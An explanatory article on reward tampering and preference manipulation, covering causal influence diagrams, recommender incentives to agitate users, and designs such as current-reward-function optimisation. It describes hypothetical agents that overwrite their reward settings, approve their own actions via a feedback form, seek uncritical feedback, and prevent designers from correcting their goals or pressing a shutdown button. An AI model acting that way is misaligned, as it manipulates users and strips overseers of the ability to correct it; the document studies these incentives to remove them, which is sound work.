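# Causal incentive analysis, recommender systems and the early warnings of reward tampering and user manipulation

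## What are reward tampering and preference manipulation, and who warned about them?

Reward tampering occurs when a machine-learning system that learns from a score raises it by interfering with whatever produces it, and may leave the intended task undone. Preference manipulation is a form of reward tampering in which the system changes what its users want, believe or click on, and they then give it a higher score. Between 2019 and 2022, a few researchers used causal diagrams, small learning experiments and simulated recommender systems to argue that ordinary training methods can reward both kinds of behaviour. Later experiments on language models reported both kinds, though it is debatable how much of this the earlier work had predicted.

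### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, with rewards instead of correct answers. At each step, the agent takes an action in some state of its environment, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to increase the expected sum of rewards, often with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid as its running example. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around the grid, and its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. The designers care about diamonds, but the training method uses only the reward number.

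Most of the subject's vocabulary comes from the same paper. The *reward process* is everything that produces the agent's score: the reward function, the data fed into it and the people who update it. The *observed reward* is the score the agent receives, and the *intended reward* is the score it would receive if the reward process measured what the designers want. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the two are the same. Tampering becomes possible once the agent's actions can make them differ.

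For many tasks, such as giving helpful answers, nobody can write down the reward function, so developers train one on human feedback. People rate the system's outputs or pick the better of two, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the system to score well with that second model. If the system can influence people's judgements, it can influence the function that scores it. Everitt and colleagues call such influence *feedback tampering*.

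Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or articles in a feed, depend on people more directly. Their usual objective is engagement, meaning clicks, likes and similar signals. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) point out that the algorithm predicts clicks while its designers hope to identify preferences, and that people can click mindlessly. For example, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study which found that the “For You” feed on the social network X treats outrage as a sign of interest. A system can do this without changing its users, so the study is evidence that engagement is a bad measure of interest, but not that the feed manipulates people.

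Recommenders gain an incentive to manipulate users when they optimise over a longer time horizon. They have traditionally been myopic, meaning they pick items to satisfy the user's current desires. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe a growing trend towards optimising long-term engagement, typically with reinforcement learning, and name YouTube and Meta among the companies leading it. Such a system is rewarded for next month's clicks, and so for anything it does to the user this month that produces them.

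### Hacking and tampering

Reward hacking is the broad term for any way of getting a high observed reward that the designers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a much-cited agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, gives the example of a cleaning robot. Its designers notice that heavy use of cleaning supplies goes with a clean office, so they reward the robot for how much bleach it uses, and it pours the bleach down the drain. Every part of the reward process works as built, but the designers chose the wrong thing to measure.

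Reward tampering is the kind of reward hacking in which the agent influences the reward process itself. For example, some versions of the video game *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to write any score it liked into memory. The original measure may have been a good one until the agent replaced it. Some papers call reward tampering wireheading, after the idea of a wire into the brain's pleasure centre. Everitt and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment in which rats kept pressing a button that stimulated their pleasure centres and forgot to eat and sleep.

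The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies. A better reward function would stop the robot from wasting bleach, but no improvement to the function will help against an agent that can overwrite it. *Concrete Problems* traces this difficulty to something the formalism hides: a reward “must be computed somewhere”, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent that acts broadly enough can reach that hardware too.

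The boundary is less clear than the two examples suggest. *Concrete Problems* also describes a robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. The paper classifies this as reward hacking caused by imperfect perception. Everitt and colleagues count interference with the information that reaches the reward function as tampering, so by their standard the robot is tampering with its reward.

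### When a user's clicks are the reward

A recommender has no access to its own scoring code, and counting clicks is hard to corrupt. But it can influence the user, who does part of the computation by deciding whether to click on an article, based on what they currently care about.

Invented numbers illustrate the incentive. Suppose a user clicks on 30 percent of a varied selection of articles. The first ten partisan articles would get only two clicks, but reading them would change the user, who would then click on 80 percent of partisan articles. Over a hundred recommendations, the varied selection gets 30 clicks, while showing only partisan articles gets 2 + 0.8 × 90 = 74. A myopic system would choose the varied selection because it has the higher click rate at the first step, 30 percent against 20 percent. A system trained to maximize total clicks over all hundred steps would favor the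 partisan articles, and its objective would not penalize changing the user.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, include the user's interests in a causal model of the problem and use a thought experiment to explain why. Alice and Bob are students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender's state records clicks, so it is the same for both students, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Any adequate model therefore needs a hidden variable for interests, with an arrow into it from earlier recommendations, because what people read can change what interests them. In this model, recommendations affect interests, interests affect clicks, and clicks affect reward.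 Kasirzadeh and Evans call the exploitation of this causal chain *user tampering*, and they argue that remedies for other kinds of reward tampering do not work for it.

Whether it counts as “tampering” depends on what the designers intended. If they wanted only clicks, observed and intended reward are the same and the system has done its job. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms sway users' emotions to collect more “likes”. They say that if this is true, and if the intended task was to serve useful content, then present-day algorithms already tamper with their reward process. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

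Not every change in a user is harmful. People change their minds because of good arguments, and any recommender will influence its users to some degree. Deciding which of these changes count as manipulation is a separate and harder problem.

### Who raised the problem

The idea that an optimal learner would take control of its own reward predates the 2019 work. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued this about AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. In 2011 Ring and Orseau modelled the idea in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by placing a programmable device, the delusion box, between the environment and the agent's senses, so that the agent could rewrite its own observations, including its reward. Let *P* be the agent's probability that such a box exists, let rewards run from 0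 to 1, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P*, and abstaining is worth at most *P·r* + (1 − *P*). The agent will therefore use the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), if not sooner. If *r* is one half, this threshold is two thirds. Ring and Orseau argued that agents built to reach a goal or to predict their inputs would use the box too. Of their four types of agent, only the one built to gain knowledge would avoid using it constantly.

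*Concrete Problems* brought the issue to mainstream machine learning in 2016. It lists tampering last among six sources of reward hacking, calls it particularly hard to avoid, and identifies cases with a human in the reward loop as the most worrying, because the agent has an incentive “to coerce or harm them in order to get reward”. One remedy it suggests is variable indifference, in which an agent maximises reward without optimising the reward function itself or trying to manipulate human behaviour. This is close to what researchers pursued over the next six years, but the paper gave the idea only a paragraph and no method. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, then popularised the recommender version of the problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), arguing that an algorithm rewarded for clicks does best by making its users more predictable, and that people with extreme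 political views tend to be easier to predict.

The more technical work followed three lines, which soon overlapped. In September 2019, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues) proposed drawing a training setup as a graph of causes and effects, with marked nodes for the agent's decisions and for what it maximises. From the graph alone, one can work out which variables the agent could gain by observing and which it could gain by controlling. Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna applied the technique to reward tampering in a paper first released in 2019 and revised in March 2021. Ryan Carey worked with Everitt on the formal definition of an incentive that later papers use.

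Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) approached the problem through learning algorithms in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A deployed recommender's outputs affect its future input data, although standard theory assumes they don't. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is any change in the data that the system itself causes. A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better, but also by changing its users or driving away those who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues warned that a detail of how a system learns may be all that keeps it from influencing its users in these ways. An engineer who changes that detail may find that the system starts to do so, even if the performance measure stays the same.

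Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh circulated the user-tampering paper in September 2021, using Everitt's diagrams to analyse current reinforcement-learning recommenders. In 2022 Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proposed estimating, before deployment, how a recommender would shift users' preferences, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed training methods that limit an agent's ability to find opportunities for manipulation. Others had already found that recommendations and feeds influence users. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier work on how recommendations affect preferences and how a changed feed affects mood, along with several simulations of feedback between recommenders and users. The safety researchers added the argument that a system trained over a long horizon has an incentive to steer this influence.

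### A small part of the field

Alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, mostly had other concerns in these years. Much of it tried to learn a better reward from human behaviour or judgements. Other researchers worried that a trained model might acquire goals of its own that differ from the reward, even where the reward is right. The papers above examine which routes to a high score a training setup leaves open. Everitt and colleagues ask how to keep an agent from tampering with a reward-learning method that is already well designed. Krueger and colleagues present managing incentives as a complement to learning rewards, one that could let a designer discourage every strategy that relies on manipulating people without having to foresee any particular one.

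Rough headcounts suggest that the causal incentives group was a small part of AI safety in 2022. In *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, Thomas and Eli (2022) put the group at about three people, and estimated 30 alignment researchers at OpenAI, 20 to 25 at DeepMind and perhaps 35 technical staff at Anthropic. Thomas, who admitted not having read the causal work in depth, did not see why causality should be the best way to do theory. Thomas and Eli's table has no row for recommender systems and lists Krueger's laboratory under a different problem. Longterm Wiki, summarising *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), gives a total of about 400 full-time workers in AI safety in 2022, which would make the causal group less than one percent of the field.

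A year later Gavin, a writer on the forum LessWrong, compiled an index of research agendas that listed four to eight people on causal foundations and one on preventing self-fulfilling predictions. It listed about 80 on the most ambitious kind of interpretability (reverse-engineering what a trained network computes) and roughly 1,000 on training models with feedback and related methods. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* still put the causal group at between one and ten people, and noted that the group's original aim had been to design environments in which agents lack an incentive to defect. The journal *Synthese* published the reward-tampering paper by Everitt and colleagues in November 2021, and the Australian National University's page for it shows 50 citations in the Scopus database. That is a modest number for a central paper in the area, even allowing for the many preprints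 that Scopus misses.

These authors worked within the field. The reward-tampering paper lists a DeepMind affiliation for all four of its authors, and the 2019 paper on incentives also came from DeepMind, with the company's co-founder Shane Legg among its authors. Krueger and Leike began their work on hidden incentives at DeepMind. Everitt and colleagues classed their own subject as "outer alignment", the field's ordinary term for getting the training objective right. Russell led the Berkeley centre best known for work on learning rewards. By 2023 Leike was at OpenAI, on the team responsible for aligning far more capable systems. The company had promised that team a fifth of its computing power.

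## How does a causal diagram show what an agent has reason to influence?

If a recommender earns more clicks by making its users partisan, people might say it has an incentive to do so. This could mean that it would score higher if its users were more partisan, that it can make them more partisan, or that it makes them more partisan as a side effect of pursuing something else. Designers who want to remove an incentive need to know which of these they are removing. *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues, gives a definition that requires both the benefit and the ability, and excludes side effects. It also gives a test for such incentives that requires only a diagram of what affects what.

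### The parts of the model

The drawing is a *causal influence diagram*. Its nodes are variables, and its arrows run from causes to effects without forming a loop. A decision node (a rectangle) stands for something the agent chooses. A utility node (a diamond) stands for something the agent's training maximises, which in reinforcement learning is the observed reward. No arrow leaves a utility node. The other variables are structure nodes.

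An arrow into a decision node is an *information link*, which means the agent can see the variable at the arrow's tail when it chooses. Any other arrow means that the variable at its head depends on the variable at its tail.

One of the paper's running examples is a recommender that chooses posts for a user. A simplified diagram has four nodes. The post is the decision, and clicks are the utility. The user's original opinion and the post both affect the user's later opinion, which the paper calls the influenced opinion. Clicks depend on the post and the influenced opinion. If the recommender has data about the original opinion, an information link runs from the original opinion to the post.

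Computing a score also requires a *structural function* for every node except the decision. This is a formula that takes the values of the node's parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and a random term, and returns the node's value. The random terms represent whatever the modeller left out and are independent of one another. They are the only source of randomness in the model, so once they have values, everything else is determined.

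The agent's policy supplies the function for the decision node, which otherwise has none. With a policy in place, the model runs from start to finish like a program. Averaging the utility over the random terms gives the policy's expected utility, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility.

The diagram and its functions together form a *structural causal influence model*. Decision analysts have used influence diagrams since the 1970s, and the structural functions come from Judea Pearl's work on causality. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, credits the combination to the statistician Philip Dawid, who proposed it in 2002 under a different name. Everitt, Carey and their co-authors later added the definitions of incentives.

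### Two copies of the decision

The post affects clicks by two routes, directly and through the user's opinion. An incentive to influence opinion should concern only the second route. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the idea with a hypothetical environment in which the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the user's opinion, and the other affects it in every other way. If the agent's choice in the first copy affects the score, the agent has an incentive to influence the user's opinion.

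The formal definition does the same job by running the model twice. In the first run, the modeller forces the decision to be some alternative *d* and notes the resulting value of the variable *X*, written $X_d$. The second run uses the same random terms and lets the policy decide as usual, but the modeller holds *X* at the value from the first run. The utility at the end is $U_{X_d}$, a *nested counterfactual*: the result of one hypothetical becomes an assumption in another. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on *X* if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

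$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa_D].$$

Here $pa_D$ is the decision context, the values the agent observes before it chooses. In words, an optimal agent's expected score would change if *X* took the value it would have under a different decision, while everything else followed the actual decision.

The formula doesn't specify which alternative decision *d* it means. An earlier version, in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), requires that, for every optimal policy, the two sides differ for some alternative decision in some context that can actually occur. Without that condition, one could choose the decision the policy was going to make anyway, and the two sides would always match. Because the condition must hold for every optimal policy, there is no incentive under this definition if some optimal policy's score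 does not depend on influencing *X*. Carey and colleagues also note that the difference between the two sides is the natural indirect effect, a statistical measure of how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

Invented numbers show how the definition works. Suppose a user starts out calm. A political post agitates the user before they decide whether to click, while an apolitical post leaves them calm. The click rates are:

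| Post | User's state | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apolitical | Calm | 0.30 |
| Political | Calm | 0.20 |
| Political | Agitated | 0.60 |

The recommender gets a click rate of 0.30 with apolitical posts and 0.60 with political ones, so its best policy is to show political posts. To test for an incentive on opinion, let *d* be the apolitical post, which leaves the user calm. Now suppose the recommender shows a political post but the user's opinion stays calm, as it would under *d*. The click rate is then 0.20 instead of 0.60, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion. A calm user likes political posts less than apolitical ones, and political posts get more clicks only because they agitate the user.

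The definition requires only that the two sides differ, so an incentive can also favour leaving people as they are. Suppose instead that agitated users click less, at a rate of 0.10 on political posts and 0.15 on apolitical ones. The best policy is now to post apolitical material, which earns 0.30. The same posts would earn 0.15 if the user's opinion were what it would have been after political posts. The recommender again has an incentive on opinion, but now it benefits from keeping the user calm. Whether an incentive is harmful therefore depends on facts outside the definition.

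The group's first definition, from 2019, was looser. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I*, an agent has an "intervention incentive" on a variable if it could score higher by setting that variable at will. Carey and colleagues objected that this counts outcomes the agent cannot bring about. For example, a chess program would always have such an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if none of its moves could cause one. Similarly, a recommender could have an intervention incentive on the user's original opinion, since that opinion affects clicks. The later definition excludes it because no post can change what the user thought before seeing it.

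### Finding a path

The calculation above needed every click rate, and designers rarely have such numbers before they build a system. *Agent Incentives* gives a test that uses only the arrows. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* exactly when a directed path (a route that follows the arrows) runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node. *X* may itself be the utility node. In the recommender's diagram, one such path runs from the post through influenced opinion to clicks, so the diagram admits an incentive on influenced opinion. It admits none on the original opinion, because no directed path runs there from the post.

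"Exactly when" combines two claims, which have separate proofs. The first is that the test is *sound*, meaning that if there is no such path, there is no incentive, whatever the structural functions are. If the path is missing, either the decision cannot affect *X* or *X* cannot affect the utility. In the first case, *X* takes the same value in the first run as it would have taken anyway, so holding it there changes nothing. In the second case, holding *X* at a different value cannot change the utility. Either way, $U_{X_d}$ equals *U* for every setting of the random terms, so the two have the same average.

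The test is also *complete*, meaning it rules out an incentive whenever the graph alone is enough to do so. Proving this requires showing that every graph with a path has at least one set of functions that produces an incentive. Carey's proof constructs such a set. The decision is 0 or 1, each node on the path copies the node before it, and every other variable is 0. The only optimal policy chooses 1, and the nodes on the path copy that value through to the utility node, so the score is 1. If *X* instead takes the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the nodes after it copy the 0, and the score is 0. This construction works for any path, so no test that uses only the graph could rule out more incentives.

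A causal diagram can rule out an incentive, but it cannot establish that a particular system has one. Completeness requires only that some system with the same graph has the incentive, which is what the copying model shows. The engineer's own system may have none. Suppose agitation makes half of all users click more and the other half click less by the same amount, whatever the post, and the recommender cannot tell the two groups apart. The path is still there because each user's clicks depend on their state of mind, but agitating people leaves the average click rate unchanged, so the recommender gains nothing by it. Carey says that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph permits one. He suggests that a proof might resemble an existing result about statistical dependence, which shows that variables are dependent in almost every model whose graph allows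 it.

The arrows also don't show how strong an effect is. If political posts earned 0.31 from agitated users instead of 0.60, they would still beat apolitical posts, and the diagram would be the same. A designer who found the path would not know whether the recommender could gain one more click per hundred posts or thirty.

### Incentives to respond

The paper also defines a *response incentive*, which describes what an agent has reason to react to. A variable has one if, under every optimal policy, some change to that variable would change the decision. Designers often want a response incentive on a shutdown button, so that the agent stops when an operator presses it. The graph admits this incentive only if the button gives the agent useful information about its score beyond what its other observations provide. Otherwise, some optimal policy ignores the button. If the agent's decisions can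 also affect whether the operator presses the button, and a press affects the score, the button lies on a path from decision to utility. The graph then admits an instrumental control incentive on the button, and the agent may gain by preventing the press. Designers want to keep the response incentive and remove the control incentive. Even then, the graph shows only whether an optimal agent might have to react to the button, not whether it would react by shutting down.

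### Rewarding predicted clicks

An incentive requires a path in the diagram, so a designer can remove the incentive by cutting the path. The designer can't stop posts from affecting opinions but can choose the utility node. *Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted from a separate model of the user's original opinion, instead of for actual clicks. In the new diagram, arrows run to predicted clicks from the post and the original opinion, but not from the influenced opinion.

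In the numerical example, the user was originally calm, so the predictor gives the political post 0.20 and the apolitical post 0.30, and the recommender now chooses the apolitical post. The recommender still has an incentive to increase predicted clicks, so it continues to look for posts that the user would like. But the site's actual clicks fall by half, from 0.60 to 0.30, and a company that sells advertising may not accept that. The predictor also has to keep using the original opinion. If engineers regularly retrain it on recent clicks, today's post can affect the user's opinion, which affects the training data and the predictor's later scores. This restores the path from the post to predicted clicks through the user's opinion.

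Carey's later version rewards the clicks that a user would give if they had seen only posts that leave their opinions unchanged. This is a special case of a path-specific objective, which scores a decision without counting its effects along chosen paths. But nobody observes these hypothetical clicks, because real users click according to the opinions they actually have.

Carey uses a lawn to show why experiments alone cannot fill the gap. In a version with slightly adjusted numbers, the grass is healthy 90 percent of the time with the sprinkler on and 10 percent of the time with it off. In one model, a random term reverses the sprinkler's effect 10 percent of the time. In another, the grass follows the sprinkler 80 percent of the time, thrives regardless of it 10 percent of the time, and dies regardless of it 10 percent of the time. Every experiment on the sprinkler gives the same results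 under both models. But suppose the sprinkler is on half the time, and someone finds healthy grass without knowing whether it was on. The chance that the grass would have been healthy with the sprinkler on is 90 percent under the first model and 100 percent under the second. Estimating hypothetical clicks involves the same kind of question, so it requires assumptions that experiments alone cannot check. Carey points to work by Micah Carroll and colleagues on preference shifts, which gives one set of assumptions that would make the estimate possible.

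### Influence as a side effect

Removing the incentive to influence a variable does not always stop the influence. Suppose calm users click on political posts at a rate of 0.40 instead of 0.20, and the other invented rates stay the same. Under the redesigned objective, political posts score 0.40 and apolitical posts score 0.30. The recommender therefore shows political posts and the user becomes agitated, just as under the old objective, even though the agitation adds nothing to the recommender's score.

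Carey defines an *impact incentive* to cover such cases. It exists if every optimal policy moves a variable away from where some baseline policy would have left it. The graphical test is easier to meet than the one for control, because it requires only that the variable and a utility node both lie downstream of the decision. The redesigned recommender meets this test, since the post affects both opinion and predicted clicks. One remedy is to penalise the agent for moving the variable away from its baseline. But the penalty makes the score depend on the variable again, which creates an instrumental control incentive to hold it in place. A recommender with such a penalty might suppress other people's political posts to keep its users calm. Carey thinks the penalty suits cases where the designers know what the variable should be and want the system to defend it. It suits opinions less well if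 users should remain free to change their minds.

Having an incentive to influence a variable is also a weaker condition than intending to influence it. Carey proposes that an agent intends to influence a variable, in one sense, if its chosen policy would do no better than some policy it now beats once the chosen policy lost its effect on that variable. Under the original objective and numbers, the value of political posts falls from 0.60 to 0.20 if the user stays calm, which is below the 0.30 for apolitical posts. Agitation is therefore the reason to post politics, and the recommender intends it in this sense. With the altered number, the value falls only to 0.40, so political posts would still win. The recommender then does not intend the agitation, although it still has an incentive to influence it, since 0.40 differs from 0.60.

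*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Ward and colleagues, tests for intention from the opposite direction. The test is, in effect, whether the worse policy would do at least as well if someone guaranteed the effect on the variable. The recommender meets it if an agitated user would click on apolitical posts at a rate of at least 0.60, but the table does not give that click rate. The two definitions can therefore give different results for the same system. Both also use a model of what the agent believes, while the control incentive uses a model of the actual environment. All three nevertheless have the same graphical test, so the arrows cannot show whether an agent chooses a post in order to agitate people or merely gains from their agitation.

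### Where the diagram comes from

The test is only as good as the diagram. Carey considers it most useful when experts know which variables affect which but do not know the exact functions. Designers often know this much about the agent, because they choose its objective and inputs, but they know much less about people. If an engineer leaves out an arrow from posts to opinions, the test will show no incentive to influence opinions, and the mathematics will not reveal the mistake. With enough experimental data, it may be possible to measure the harmful behaviour directly, without the diagram.

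Two correct diagrams of the same software can also lead to different conclusions. An example that Carey attributes to Paul Christiano uses Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning that estimates the future reward of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. If the whole program is the agent, its decision affects the next state of the world, which affects the reward, so the diagram allows for an incentive to influence that state. If only the part that picks the highest estimate is the agent, its utility is the estimate, which depends on the current state and the action. No path runs from the decision through the next state to the estimate, so the incentive disappears, although the program behaves the same. Everitt and his co-authors describe the same problem in their essay on incentives, for systems in which one component chooses actions and another scores them.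 A finding of "no incentive" is therefore of little use unless the modeller justifies where they drew the boundary of the agent.

The definitions and proofs also cover only one decision, whereas a recommender makes thousands. With several decisions, the incentive at one step can depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey illustrates this with a two-digit lock that opens on 9, 9. If the first digit is 9, the agent has an incentive to control the second. If the first digit is 8, the second makes no difference, so the agent has no incentive to control it. An analyst can still rule out incentives at one step by treating the other decisions as ordinary chance variables and looking for a path. If there is no path, the agent has no incentive at that step, whatever it does at the others. Another approach treats the agent's whole policy as one decision, but this doesn't show which step an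 incentive belongs to.

The single-agent test is reliable only for ruling incentives out, and other people's strategies can undermine even that. The test assumes that everyone else behaves in a fixed way. But people who write posts may watch what the recommender promotes and adjust their writing to match. The recommender's policy then affects what they write through a path that the diagram may not show. Carey warns that incentives could arise in such settings even where the test rules them out.

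The definition also describes what optimal policies have in common, but training may produce a policy that is far from optimal. A recommender that never tried a political post on an agitated user would have no data showing the 0.60 click rate, and it could keep choosing apolitical posts indefinitely. By the definition, it would still have an incentive to agitate its users.

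## Why would an agent tamper with its reward, and which designs remove the reason?

The usual diagram of a reinforcement-learning problem has nodes for states, actions and rewards. It treats the reward function as a fixed formula that turns states into rewards, so it cannot show an incentive to change that function. Everitt and colleagues made the reward function a variable that the agent's actions can affect, then looked for objectives that leave no harmful path from the agent's actions to its reward.

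### Two routes to a higher score

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, Everitt and colleagues represent the two settings of the reward program as tiles that the agent can step on. The reward at time *t* is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The designers start the diamond setting at +1 and the rock setting at −1. Whenever the agent stands on a setting's tile, that setting flips between +1 and −1.

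An agent that ignores the tiles and brings one diamond to the goal area gets a reward of 1 per step from then on. If it instead flips the rock setting and brings a rock as well as the diamond, its observed reward rises to 2 per step, while the intended reward falls to 1 − 1 = 0. A standard agent therefore sets both parameters to +1 and collects every rock and diamond.

One kind of path in the diagram runs from action to reward through the positions of the rocks and diamonds, as the designers intended. The other runs through the settings and permits tampering. Everitt and colleagues claim only that standard agents *may* have an incentive to tamper, because a reward function that already gave every state the maximum reward would leave them nothing to gain. At the opposite extreme, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if rewiring guarantees a reward higher than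 any genuine one, the optimal policy rewires whenever it can.

When human feedback trains the reward function, the harmful path is longer, because the action affects the feedback, which affects the function, which affects the reward. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, an AI that runs a city learns residents' preferences from a web form. It discovers that it can fill in the form itself, and soon it approves all its own actions. The 2019 version treated feedback tampering as a separate problem, while the 2021 revision counts it as tampering with the reward function.

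An agent can also corrupt the reward function's inputs without changing the function. In another version of the grid, the function receives only a view of the agent's tile and the eight around it. One special tile adds a fake diamond to this view, like a picture taped in front of a camera. The agent can fill the view with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area, where the function counts them as real. The harmful path runs from the action through the view to the reward.

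Developers could encrypt the reward function or put it out of the agent's reach. But Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most such defences, so they looked for agent designs that would gain nothing by tampering with the reward function.

### Scoring plans with the current function

A standard agent that plans ahead scores each future state with whatever reward function will be in force by then. Under the proposed change, which Everitt and colleagues call *current-RF optimization* (RF stands for reward function), the agent scores each future state with the function in force now. If *t* is the present and *k* a later time, the standard agent maximises the sum of $R(S_k; \Theta_k)$, and the redesigned agent maximises the sum of $R(S_k; \Theta_t)$.

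In the grid, flipping the rock setting and piling up rocks is now a bad plan, because today's setting counts each rock as −1. The agent can't change today's setting because it was in place before the agent chose its action.

For this to work, the agent must be able to evaluate the reward function on states it has not visited. This is often feasible because the function is usually a computer program. A model that predicts reward from experience is not a safe substitute. If the agent steps on the tiles by accident a few times, it will learn that flipped settings bring high rewards, and an accurate model will then predict high rewards for flipping them.

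Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines", hypothetical programs that can rewrite all their own code, including their goals. Their paper adds an explanation of which path each proposed remedy removes. It also examines the possibility that the agent's goal may change while it is working, a complication that Schmidhuber's solution left open.

Suppose the settings reward both rocks and diamonds at first, and later only diamonds. The agent will carry rocks into the goal area and then carry them out again to make room, which is *time-inconsistent* behaviour. Designers can build the agent to plan with or without awareness of such changes, and this choice determines how the agent responds to correction.

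Suppose the designers made a mistake, so the function starts out rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds, and they intend to fix it. An aware agent predicts that the correction would make it stop gathering rocks. By its current function that is a loss, so it prevents the correction, protects the wrong function and keeps gathering rocks. The path responsible runs through the agent's own later behaviour:

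$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

The agent's current action affects its next reward function, which affects its next action and therefore the state that today's function will score. If today's function were right, the incentive to influence the next one would be useful, because the agent would guard today's function against accidents and attackers.

An unaware agent plans as if all its later actions will serve its current reward function. Under that assumption a correction changes nothing, so the agent has no reason to resist one. It gathers rocks until the designers fix the settings, and then it gathers diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call an agent *weakly corrigible* if it has no incentive to prevent such corrections.

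The unaware agent will also reverse its own goal by accident if the shortest route to a diamond crosses the settings tiles. In a more serious example from the paper, an agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop. The agent may know that its user wants only a million diamonds and will object to more, but it starts the process anyway because its current reward function rewards every diamond. Designers could add penalties for such actions, but Everitt and colleagues leave open whether this can work reliably in complex environments.

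Engineers may also end up with one of these agents without meaning to, through their choice of learning algorithm. SARSA may produce aware agents because it evaluates the actions an agent will actually take. Q-learning may produce unaware ones because it assumes the agent will always take the action that looks best, even when it won't. Switching between these two standard algorithms could therefore affect whether an agent resists correction.

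### Three assumptions about the reward function

The case for the unaware agent assumes that its reward function is private, uninformative about the world, and state-based.

A *private* reward function affects the world only through the agent's own behaviour. A function is not private if, for example, a trader can read its settings and gives diamonds only to agents whose functions reward rocks. Changing the rock setting would then bring in diamonds, which the current function values, so the agent would have a reason to change it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a general test for such incentives. Whenever the agent's goal changes, the test caps the value of the resulting state, as judged by the old goal, at what it would have been if the goal had not changed. If this cap changes which actions are best, the agent had an incentive to change its goal.

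A reward function is *uninformative* if the agent can learn nothing new about the world from it. The assumption that it is uninformative fails if, for example, the designers raise the diamond setting only when they have seen diamonds behind a wall. The next setting would then help the agent decide where to look. Even an unaware agent could gain by influencing the designers' updates to make them more informative.

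A *state-based* reward function scores the rocks and diamonds, not what the reward function itself will be. If the current function also gave points for later having a function that gives higher rewards, the agent could earn those points by rewriting its reward function. An agent that scores plans with its current function would then have a reason to tamper.

The grid satisfies all three assumptions because its designers built it that way. Privacy is harder to guarantee for a deployed system, since people who learn what it rewards may change how they treat it.

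### Learning what the designers want

So far the designers have known the right settings. In the feedback version of the grid, each of the user's true settings is randomly +1 or −1, and the agent has to find out which. It can visit an expert, who reports the settings correctly, or a fool, who approves of everything. A simple reward model treats the feedback as correct whichever one the agent visits.

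Suppose the goal area has room for one rock and one diamond. After visiting the expert, the agent brings only the items the user wants, one on average, so observed and intended reward both average 1 per step. After visiting the fool, it brings both items and observes a reward of 2, but the intended reward averages 0 because each item is as likely to be unwanted as wanted. A standard agent therefore goes to the fool, where the observed reward is higher.

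Using the current reward function helps only if the agent is unaware. In a variant where the expert and the fool chase the agent, an aware agent runs from both. Once one of them catches it, it runs only from the other. An unaware agent wanders until it meets one of them. It has no incentive to seek out the fool, but it may still meet the fool first, so the designers have to make correct feedback much more likely than incorrect feedback.

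Another remedy is *direct learning*, in which the agent maximises the intended reward itself, although it never observes it. The agent treats feedback as evidence about the user's true settings and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. If $\Theta_*$ stands for the true settings, then for any policy $\pi$ and possible value $\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[P(\Theta_* = \theta \mid \text{states, feedback}) \mid \pi] = P(\Theta_* = \theta).$$

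The agent cannot expect any plan to move its beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose it starts with a probability of one half that the user wants rocks. The expert's answer will move this to 1 or 0 with equal chance, so the average remains one half. The fool says yes whatever the truth is, so an agent that knows this learns nothing from the answer. The agent's only remaining reason to influence feedback is to make it more informative.

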